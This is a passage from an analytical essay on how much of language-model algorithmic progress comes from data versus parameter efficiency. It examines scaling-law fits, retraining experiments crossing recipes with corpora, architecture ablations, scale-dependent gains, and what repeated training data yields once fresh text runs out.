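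Both teams also added assumptions that keep coefficients small, though of different kinds. Ho and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each coefficient. If the sample determines only a weighted sum of two trends, this penalty is smallest when all progress is assigned to the trend with the larger weight and the other trend is set to zero. With the preferred coefficients, the data trend has the larger weight once N and D are both more than about eight times their smallest values. This could partly explain why the parameter trend is close to zero, at −0.001. The penalty cannot explain the large negative parameter trends in several other fits, since it discourages those too.

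Erdil and Besiroglu used normal priors centered on zero, which penalize the square of each coefficient and so favor spreading progress over both trends in proportion to their weights. Their fitted constants put AlexNet's compute term at 0.71 and its data term at 0.86, so the compute error (0.29) was about twice the data error (0.14). The priors alone would therefore make the compute trend about twice the data trend. The fitted compute trend is more than eight times the data trend, so the priors can account for only a small part of that ratio.

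The main weakness of the vision result is the lack of variation in dataset size. Among models trained on the same images, a researcher can separate r from s only by checking whether yearly gains shrink as compute grows. Dataset size does vary in the language sample, but the estimated exponents are so small that this variation has little effect on the loss. Because the inputs and corpora differ, the two results describe different things and could both be correct, but the statistical evidence is too weak to show that either is.

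### Experiments that would identify the split

A researcher could learn more from a few unbalanced training runs than from hundreds of published models. The table below uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants to predict the results of two runs, each with a budget of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

| | 0.1 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
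| Parameter term | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Data term | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| Fall in loss if effective parameters double | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Fall in loss if effective data doubles | 0.05 | 0.18 |

An algorithm that doubles effective parameters helps the small model most, and one that doubles effective data helps the large model most. The differences exceed 0.1, while the fitted law for unfiltered text in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* had an average error of 0.022. The researcher would need to make these runs with methods from different years, tuning each method separately and using the same corpus and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) for all of them.

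Most existing retraining studies lack this design. Gundlach and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers on the same corpus, C4, but used 40 tokens per parameter in their scaling experiments and 20 in their ablations, which remove one improvement at a time. Because data grew in proportion to model size, the results measure savings in compute but don't show which input an improvement augmented.

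The researcher would also have to vary unique tokens and epochs separately to distinguish a method that needs less distinct text from one that needs fewer passes over it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) does this for current methods, using models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. It estimates how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth relative to a fresh one. That value depends on model size, tokens per parameter and how many such tokens have already been added. Repeating the experiments with an older method would show whether algorithms have become better at using repeated text.

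Measuring the effect of better text requires a comparison that keeps the algorithm fixed and changes the corpus. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds an explicit term for data quality to the scaling law. With such a term, a researcher could measure the gains from cleaner text separately from the gains from learning better from the same text, instead of counting both as one trend.

### The best ratio of tokens to parameters

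Changes in the compute-optimal ratio are a cheaper source of evidence, because researchers already measure it for other reasons. From the balance condition, at a fixed budget, the optimal number of parameters per token grows at the rate

2(s − r)/(α + β)

With the preferred coefficients of Ho and colleagues, the optimal number of tokens per parameter halves every year. If the same total trend were all in the parameter term, it would roughly double every year. Starting from 20 in 2022, the optimum in 2026 would be about 1.3 in the first case and about 275 in the second. It would still be 20 if the two trends were equal.

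| Measurement | Conditions | Optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Standard transformer | About 20 |
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, 2025 | Several ways of selecting text | 10 to 12 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Plain transformer | 5 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | With a boundary operator | 6 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | With model growth | 7 to 8 |

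The 2022 figure appears sound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that it stays near 20 under three ways of counting the original models' parameters. The 2026 figures come from *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026), which found the best ratio for each architecture at five compute budgets.

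The fall from 20 to 5 is weak evidence of data-augmenting progress, because the three studies used different corpora and training recipes, and those differences could explain the fall. Taken at face value, the fall implies data-augmenting progress at about half the pace that the preferred language fit does. The ratio also depends on how the tokenizer divides text. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the optimal number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant across tokenizers, while the optimal number of tokens does not. But tokenizers are unlikely to explain the whole fall, since each token would have to cover four times as much text, and Chen and colleagues used GPT-2's tokenizer from 2019. Differences in compute do not explain it either. In the reanalysis of the 2022 data, the ratio fell by only about 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, and Chen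 and colleagues used fairly small budgets.

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems. The best-known early example, *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), reported that better data shifts the optimum toward larger models, as data-augmenting progress would. The 2025 measurements do not clearly show such a shift. The best selection method in that study, which favors documents similar to benchmark questions, needed 4.7 times less compute than training on unfiltered text to reach the same accuracy. If that gain had been purely data-augmenting, the optimum should have fallen from about 10 tokens per parameter to about 2, but it was similar for every selection method. This test is loose because the gain was measured by benchmark accuracy, and text chosen to resemble a benchmark can raise accuracy on it without making each token more informative in general.

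For architecture, the 2026 results suggest parameter-augmenting progress. Chen and colleagues' boundary operator is a small addition to a transformer that rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of an earlier group. It leaves the number of parameters and the FLOP per token unchanged, and it improved training as much as using 1.12 to 1.25 times the compute would, with the larger gain at the larger budget. A gain of that size should raise the optimal number of tokens per parameter from 5 to about 6 if it is all parameter-augmenting, and lower it to between 4.0 and 4.5 if it is all data-augmenting. Chen and colleagues measured 6, but they rounded the ratios to whole numbers, so the true shift could be much smaller or larger than one token per parameter.

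The results for model growth look stronger but are harder to interpret. In this method, the network gains layers partway through training, so for much of the run it is smaller than its final size and each token takes less compute. One such model grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters. If the ratio counts the parameters of the finished model, this saving alone would raise the ratio from 5 to between 6 and 7, even if the network used its parameters no better.

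## Retraining experiments on architectures and text corpora

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate does not separate better data from better use of the same data. In a later note to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, lead author Anson Ho calls the finding that most gains came from data efficiency "pretty weak evidence". The intervals were very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated gains to parameter efficiency. Retraining gives more direct evidence, because a researcher can train an old design on new text and a new design on old text, then measure how much each change saves.

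### Millidge's argument that progress came from data

In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress in language models is really progress in training data. His main example is Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. He considers their architectures and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's corpus was larger and contained a lot of synthetic text, written by other models, on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resembles the benchmarks. Millidge also noted that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

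Millidge relied on experience and offered no measurements. He made an exception for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which he considered a true algorithmic advance, though heavily dependent on data. He also thought that architectures and optimizers had begun to contribute more in 2025 than in the previous few years.

The Qwen3 comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data quality because Qwen3 was also trained on more data. Spending is even weaker evidence about that effect. One critic replied that AI companies spend much more on researchers and experimental compute than on human labelling.

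A more important objection is that Millidge was writing about benchmark scores, whereas Ho and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank. Synthetic mathematics problems can raise a benchmark score without helping a model predict an encyclopedia article. In a 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes likewise expects better data to improve benchmarks and applications but probably not perplexity. Millidge could therefore be right about benchmarks even if the gains in perplexity came mostly from something other than better data. The choice of corpus does affect perplexity, as the experiment with added Wikipedia text showed, but mainly when the new text resembles the test text.

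Ho considers Millidge's argument the best one for the importance of data, and finds the part about synthetic data and distillation the strongest. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The 3% excludes the teacher's own training, so part of the saving comes from how researchers count compute. Ho also doubts that distillation and synthetic data explain enough of the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude them still found very fast progress.

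Millidge proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each year, using the same compute, to see where the gains come from. He expected the data to account for much more of the gains than the design.

### Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Han published a larger version of this test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text corpus. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimizer, the starting values of the parameters and the learning rate, which scales each change to the parameters during training. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The first corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, draws on much broader scrapes of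 the web and keeps the pages that a trained classifier predicts will improve a model.

Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they trained models of different sizes and chose the model with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same corpus. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, the same batch size and a context of 2,048 tokens. Losses on different corpora are not comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They calculated how much less compute a new recipe or corpus needed to reach the score of an old one.

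At 10^19 FLOP, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0-fold for corpora and 3.7-fold for recipes. Patel and Han also give yearly rates, with intervals of one standard deviation. The last column of the table compounds these rates over six years.

| What changed | Gain per year | Interval | Over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 1.24-fold | 1.19 to 1.29 | 3.6-fold |
| Corpus only | 1.51-fold | 1.45 to 1.57 | 11.9-fold |
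| Both | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 | 15.0-fold |

Progress was uneven from year to year. The Pile, a corpus with 22 sources including scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The recipe of the open model GPT-NeoX beat GPT-2's at the smaller budgets but lost to it at the largest, which may be noise in the benchmark. Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty for recipes to be larger than their intervals show, because results are sensitive to the learning rate and they could try only a limited set of rates.

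### Compute savings and text savings

The 12.0-fold gain is a compute multiplier, so a developer with the newest corpus needs a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. This figure alone does not determine how much less text the developer needs. If better text acts purely like more text, the developer can keep the model at its old size and train on a twelfth as many tokens. If the model and the number of tokens shrink in equal proportion, each falls by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. The model sizes that Patel and Han found to be best for each corpus could show which case is closer to the truth. The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters hardly moved in the 2025 comparison of selection methods, which points toward the smaller saving in text.

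Both figures count tokens seen. The experiment provides even less evidence about unique tokens, because Patel and Han compared corpora when fresh text was plentiful. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest run, of 10^19 FLOP, processes about 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText could supply it without repetition.

Filtering also uses up raw text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied the filters of DCLM-Baseline, a heavily curated corpus, to a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and only 2.1% of the tokens remained. A developer using a filter this strict would need about 48 raw tokens for each token kept. If training on the filtered text took 12 times fewer tokens, the developer would still need four times as much raw text as before. If it took 3.5 times fewer, the developer would need about 14 times as much. UltraFineWeb uses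 different filters, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a corpus can save compute while requiring more raw text.

### Why the separate gains do not multiply

Patel and Han describe the gains from recipes and corpora as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and modeled each score as the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect, which explained 88% of the variance in scores.

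If the two compute multipliers were also independent, the joint gain would be their product, about 44-fold. The measured joint gain is about 15-fold, a third of that. The yearly shortfall is about 2.3 standard errors, based on the published intervals and assuming independent errors. Noise could explain the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

An additive fit can be good even when the combined gain falls far short of the product of the separate gains. The four extreme combinations, for example, have gains of 1, 3.7, 12 and 15. An additive fit to the logarithms of these gains explains 94% of the variance, even though the last gain is a third of what independence would predict. The corpus effect is so large that it dominates the variance, whatever happens when a developer makes both changes. The 88% is therefore evidence that new corpora help with both old and new recipes, but not that the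 savings multiply.

One possible reason for the shortfall is that the improvements overlap, since clean text may remove some of the difficulty that newer recipes were designed to handle. The conversion from scores to compute could also contribute. Additive scores imply multiplicative savings only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for every combination of recipe and corpus. If the curve bends, the joint saving can be smaller or larger than the product of the separate savings. Imperfect tuning is a third possible reason, since a recipe may need a different learning rate on a different corpus, and Patel and Han trained each cell of the grid only once.

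The shortfall affects how much of the joint gain is credited to each component. Suppose they measured each separate gain with the other component held at its 2019 version. If the corpus changes first, it gives a 12-fold gain and the recipe then adds 1.25-fold. If the recipe changes first, it gives a 3.7-fold gain and the corpus then adds about 4.1-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the corpus accounts for 92% of the joint gain in the first order and 52% in the second, and the Shapley average is 72%. Better text contributed more than the recipe in both orders, though only barely in the second.

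### Corpus gains at larger scale

Patel and Han warn that better corpora may matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so developers have to choose its training text carefully, whereas a large model can still learn from mediocre text. They also think small experiments understate the value of better recipes. Many architecture changes mainly kept large training runs stable or made long contexts practical, and neither benefit shows up as a compute saving at 10^19 FLOP. If they are right on both points, corpora account for a smaller share of progress at the frontier than in their grid.

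Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes, for different numbers of steps, on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of that sample. They then measured loss on three other text collections. At low compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With models of at least 330 million parameters and enough training, it gave better results than all five filtered versions, partly because filtering leaves less text, so models train on the same text more times.

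For real corpora, this reversal may occur only at much larger compute budgets. Mohri and colleagues varied the sample size to predict when it would occur for a 240-trillion-token Common Crawl collection. They estimate that the unfiltered collection could become better to train on than RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered corpus, at around 10^30 FLOP, which is 100 billion times the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiment. A stricter filter leaves less text, so it could lose its advantage at a smaller budget.

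Gundlach and colleagues report that the developers of DCLM-Baseline claimed a tenfold gain in compute efficiency for it. They add that most older web corpora in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Large gains from text therefore seem to persist well above 10^19 FLOP, but they depend greatly on which corpora a researcher compares.

These results also depend on the benchmark. OLMES consists largely of questions in ordinary English prose, which may explain why the Pile, which includes code and specialist papers, did so badly. The classifier behind UltraFineWeb selects text that improves models, so some of the 12-fold gain may reflect a closer match between corpus and benchmark rather than generally better text. A coding benchmark would probably rank the corpora differently.

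Most of the corpora are different selections from Common Crawl. Patel and Han acknowledge that developers can improve a finite stock of text only so far by selecting from it. They did not test newly collected sources, text written by human experts or synthetic data. Their results cover only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and not reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the recent gains in capability.

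### Removing one architectural improvement at a time

In experiments published in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues instead kept the corpus fixed and changed the architecture and training method. In the first set, they started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

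| Improvement | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW instead of plain stochastic gradient descent, an older optimizer | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions applied inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Less than 1.05-fold |

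As in Patel and Han's grid, the gains do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer without four of the modern components. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version needs 3.55 times less compute, but the measured saving was only 1.33-fold. They suggest that an old component works worse in a modern design than it did in its original one, so removing one component at a time exaggerates its value. The size of the gap depends on the method, since the 1.33 comes from curves fitted through many runs and a comparison of individual runs gives 2.7.

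The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach this loss. Estimates from other work add further gains of about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3-fold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better tokenizers. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate.

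### Gains that grow with scale

The second set of experiments explains much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4. They fitted the lowest loss at each compute budget as

L = 1.9 + K·C^(−γ)

where 1.9 is the irreducible loss and K is a constant. The exponent γ was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM.

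An improvement that multiplies effective compute by a constant m replaces C with m·C. This changes K but not γ, so on a graph with logarithmic axes the new line runs parallel to the old one. The lines for transformers and LSTMs are not parallel. Setting their losses equal gives the compute that an LSTM needs to match a transformer, as a multiple of the transformer's own compute C:

gain = (K_L/K_T)^(1/γ_L)·C^(γ_T/γ_L − 1)

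The subscripts stand for LSTM and transformer. The exponents above give C a power of about 0.39, so the gain grows 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. The next table is calculated from the published fits.

| Compute used by the modern transformer | Multiple an LSTM needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6 |
| 10^16 FLOP | 15 |
| 10^17 FLOP | 37 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 91 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,600 |

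The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. Only the first row lies entirely within the measured range, because an LSTM would already need about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP to match the transformer in the second row.

Such a gain does not fit the definitions of effective parameters and effective data, whose multipliers depend only on the date. In the scaling law, the change has to appear in α, β or both, because the compute exponent satisfies

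1/γ = 1/α + 1/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.186 for transformers, which gives a γ of 0.093. The LSTM's γ of 0.067 would follow if both of its exponents were 0.134, if α were 0.105 and β were still 0.186, or if α were still 0.186 and β were 0.105. Gundlach and colleagues kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, so their results fit all three cases.

A regression with fixed exponents can make this kind of gain look like steady invention. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models that share one mixture-of-experts transformer design but use more compute every year. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. Ho and colleagues let the exponents change in some variants of their regression, but those variants probably could not have detected the difference.

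### The total and its uncertainty

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of leading models in 2023. They originally estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold since 2012, with close to 90% of it dependent on scale. The abstract of their conference paper still gives that total, but a revised version lowers it to 3,360-fold and the scale-dependent share to 88%. These percentages are shares of the logarithm of the gain. The revised total is the product of 352-fold for the move from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7-fold for the move to the compute-optimal split of Hoffmann and colleagues, and 2.6-fold for everything else. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the paper, summarized the original version in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which gives 91% for the two scale-dependent changes at the larger budgets of 2025.

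The total depends heavily on the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap 25% smaller or larger while keeping the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also note that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. On the other hand, their sequences were only 128 tokens long, which gave transformers little opportunity to use more distant text.

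The results also agree less closely with Ho and colleagues than they seem to. The revised paper reports a remaining gap of 6.5-fold, but it compares a 22,000-fold figure for nine years of progress with a 3,360-fold figure for eleven. Over eleven years, the 2.83-fold annual rate that Gundlach and colleagues take from the earlier study would compound to more than 90,000-fold, making the gap about 28-fold.

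The earlier estimate also doesn't count one part of the 3,360-fold gain, the 3.7-fold gain from dividing the same compute better between N and D. Ho and colleagues' equation takes N and D as inputs, so a better split changes those inputs and doesn't affect the time trends. Without this gain, the comparable total is about 900-fold. The 3.7-fold figure is doubtful because Gundlach and colleagues calculated it from a published formula without training any models. Ho and colleagues, in the published version of their study, estimate a saving of only 1.6-fold at the much larger scale of PaLM.

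Some readers took the remaining gap as an estimate of how much better data had contributed. Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, rejected this interpretation in the online discussion of Millidge's argument. The paper does not claim that data fills the gap or that its results explain improvements in capability more broadly. Gundlach et al. measured loss on one corpus and ran no experiments with different datasets.

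### Replies from Ho, Byrnes and Forethought

Ho accepts that scale-dependent gains probably explain a good part of his estimate, but does not consider the question settled. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and the dependence on scale might change over that range. He also points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year with little growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms explain that poorly, and he thinks improved data is a better explanation. The two explanations can overlap, since better data could change the slope of the scaling curve.

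Byrnes goes further and estimates that, apart from the transformer and the better split of compute, changes to the learning algorithm have improved compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He treats data as a separate category and attributes most of the progress implied by Epoch AI's eight-month halving time to the regression method. In his example, an architecture's advantage is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, so a regression shows a tenfold improvement between those years even though nobody changed the algorithm.

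One reply was that the regression should find no progress if later models with the same compute were no better, because the sample contains models of different sizes from the same years. That is true in principle, but compute and date rise together in the data.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests that this might be the product of a sixfold saving from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from faster software and eightfold from better data. His factors for algorithms and data are not far from Patel and Han's 3.7 for recipes and 12 for corpora. But Byrnes chose his factors to show that the total was plausible, so they don't confirm Patel and Han's experiment.

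Byrnes's estimate for learning algorithms may also be too low. A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists methods from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two leading open models, that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. These include new forms of attention, finer-grained mixtures of experts and a newer optimizer. Byrnes had raised his estimate from 3–5× to 10× after comments from readers.

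Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to work out how efficiency would improve if compute stopped growing. From 2017 to 2025, the efficiency gain is 21,400-fold if compute rises as it did in practice, but 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP, with nearly all of that smaller gain coming from the move to transformers. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Forethought thinks the true dependence on scale may be even stronger, because two other studies found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. One estimated a 7-fold advantage at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold advantage at 10^20 FLOP, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold advantage.

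### How much came from text and how much from architecture

Patel and Han start with GPT-2, after the move to transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues start with LSTMs and keep the corpus fixed. The two experiments can be roughly combined at 10^19 FLOP, where the published fits imply a gain of about 130-fold from LSTMs to early transformers, and Patel and Han's joint gain multiplies that by 15. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer then accounts for about 64% of the total, better text for 26% and later recipes for 10%. These percentages are only a guide, because the calculation mixes loss with benchmark scores, extrapolates the LSTM curve and omits improvements in text before 2019.

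Even so, they suggest that the answer depends on the starting date. Since 2019, better text has probably saved more compute than better recipes, at least for small models on general English benchmarks. Since 2012, the transformer has probably contributed more than either, and its share increases with scale.

The corpus result gives some support to the data-augmenting split in the preferred language fit, because that fit counts better text as effective data. But it supports only the part that comes from text quality. Neither experiment tested whether newer algorithms need less text of the same quality to reach a given loss. If nearly all progress is data-augmenting, as in that fit, most of the transformer's advantage must also lie in the data term, but Gundlach and colleagues' runs are equally consistent with an advantage in the parameter term.

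## What each kind of progress predicts when data runs short

The retraining experiments don't establish whether newer algorithms need less text of the same quality. A forecaster can ignore that question while fresh text is plentiful, but once developers have used all the available text, the forecast depends on whether effective parameters or effective data are growing.

### The floor set by a fixed dataset

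Suppose a developer has D unique tokens, cannot get more, and trains for one epoch. With algorithmic progress in both terms, the scaling law is

L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−r·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−s·t)

As the model grows, the parameter term approaches zero and the loss approaches a floor of E plus the data term. If s is zero, this floor stays at E + B/D^β however large the model becomes. Parameter-augmenting progress shrinks only the parameter term, so a developer can get close to the floor with a smaller model but can't go below it. Data-augmenting progress shrinks the data term, which lowers the floor.

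Under Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a reducible loss of 0.89, and its floor is 0.54 above E. The table shows how much each kind of progress lowers the reducible loss when the model and the training text stay the same.

| Growth in the effective input | Reducible loss, effective parameters grow | Reducible loss, effective data grows |
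|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10-fold | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 100-fold | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The distance to the floor can also be expressed as compute. In a compute-optimal model, the parameter term makes up β/(α + β) of the reducible loss, or 45% with these exponents. A developer with unlimited text could reduce loss by as much as removing this term entirely would by training a model 5.9 times as large on 8.5 times as many tokens, which takes 50 times the compute. After the text runs out, larger models and parameter-augmenting progress can therefore contribute at most the equivalent of a 50-fold increase in compute between them, whatever the size of the dataset. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2024) reports a similar result from a toy model with 300 trillion tokens, in which the gains from larger models level off after the equivalent of about two further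 orders of magnitude of compute.

The vision formula has the same structure, with compute in place of parameters. Erdil and Besiroglu predict that models with plenty of images and little compute improve much faster over the years than models with plenty of compute and few images.

### How long the data term takes to halve

To halve the data term with the same text, effective data has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/β). With a data exponent of 0.37, from the refitted law of Hoffmann and colleagues, that factor is about 6.5. If effective data grows at a continuous rate g_D, the time this takes is

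ln 2/(β·g_D)

The table applies the formula to the published growth rates. The resulting times are illustrations, not forecasts from the papers, especially where a rate estimated from images is applied to text.

| Source of the growth rate | Effective data per year | Years to halve, exponent of 0.37 | Years to halve, the source's own exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, preferred fit | × 3.5 | 1.5 | 18 |
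| Vision | × 1.5 | 5 | 36 |
| No data-augmenting progress | × 1 | Never | Never |

Judging by the third column, a shortage of text could be a brief delay or a lasting limit, depending on the estimate used. That conclusion is shaky for vision. The five-year figure comes from the published rate of 38%, but the ratio of the printed coefficients gives about six years. The top of the published interval gives 1.4 years, and the bottom is a negative rate, at which the data term would never halve.

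The last column shows a more basic problem. Since g_D is s/β, β cancels when both values come from the same fit, and the halving time is ln 2/s. In the preferred language fit, s is 0.038, so halving takes about 18 years. The growth of 3.5-fold a year looks fast because the fitted exponent, 0.030, is so small. With that exponent, effective data would have to grow ten-billion-fold to halve the data term. Combining the same growth rate with an exponent of 0.37 makes the term shrink 12 times as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated. Their other published fits differ in the same way, with halving times of 0.5 to 1.6 years using the larger exponent and 10 to 18 years using each fit's own exponent.

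A growth rate of effective data is therefore hard to interpret without the exponent used to calculate it. If the data term shrinks by 3.8% a year and the true exponent is 0.37, effective data grows by only about 11% a year.

Eighteen years is not a reliable forecast either. The preferred fit omits the irreducible loss, so part of its data term may be error that no algorithm can remove. If half of that term were irreducible, the same yearly fall would come from a term half as large, which would halve in about nine years at its initial rate. A refit with a realistic irreducible loss would probably also change s and β. The sample does not determine the halving time to within a factor of two, and perhaps not to within a factor of ten.

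### Repeating the text

A developer who runs out of fresh text can train on the old text again. The standard account of what this achieves comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on subsets of the web corpus C4. Their law replaces the number of tokens with an amount of effective data that takes repetition into account. For U unique tokens and k repetitions (the number of epochs minus one), it is

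D′ = U·[1 + k*·(1 − e^(−k/k*))]

The fitted constant k* is about 15, so each pass is worth about one-fifteenth less than the pass before it. Adding up these contributions gives the expression in brackets. As k grows, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ approaches 16U, so even unlimited repetition is worth no more than 16 times the original text. The next table uses this formula with a data exponent of 0.37.

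| Epochs | Compute, same model | Effective data | Data term remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1 | 1.0U | 100% |
| 2 | × 2 | 2.0U | 78% |
| 4 | × 4 | 3.7U | 62% |
| 16 | × 16 | 10.5U | 42% |
| 64 | × 64 | 15.8U | 36% |
| No limit | No limit | 16U | 36% |

Repeating data turns compute into effective data, at a rate that starts nearly one for one and falls toward zero. The four-epoch row matches the experiments well. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion.

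The law also has a matching formula for excess parameters, in which parameters beyond what the text can support add less and less. Excess parameters lost value faster than repeated tokens, so Muennighoff and colleagues advised putting more of any additional compute into epochs than into model size. They knew that too many epochs or parameters could make the loss rise again, which their formula could not represent, but they expected suitable regularization (restrictions that discourage memorizing) to prevent this.

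Researchers still used the law two years later. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), for example, used it to compare how much two kinds of language model benefit from repeated text. Work in 2026 replaced the law's central assumption that repetition can be useless but never harmful.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* counts repeated tokens in full but adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version, the law is

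L = E + A/N^α + B/[U·(1 + k)]^β + G·k·N/U

where G is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the number of parameters per unique token. This version fits better than the 2023 law, even on the published results of Muennighoff and colleagues, which played no part in developing it. The two laws also give opposite advice. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 law favors 950 million parameters and seven epochs, whereas the most detailed version of the new law favors 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. When the researchers trained both models, the larger one reached a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 19.3.

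Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly instead of inferring it from a fitted law. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, in line with the 2023 law. After that, the value fell much faster. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after about

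2.7·(D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D is the number of tokens seen. That is between four and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Under the 2023 law, the average falls to one half only after about 25 epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be checked ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, which is impossible under the older law.

These measurements greatly lower the estimated benefit of repeating data. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones at that point, repeating the text is equivalent to having about three times as much of it, rather than 16 times. The data term then falls by about a third. Under the 2023 law, eight epochs would halve it.

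The two 2026 papers disagree about what happens with more compute. Chai and Xiong predict that the loss rises, however the compute is split between model size and epochs. But they considered only runs with at least 5 tokens seen per parameter, and the successful 2.2-billion-parameter model in the other paper had about 0.7. A developer with a lot of compute may therefore do better with a very large model and few epochs, which leads back toward the single-epoch floor. Neither paper tested this near the scale of leading models.

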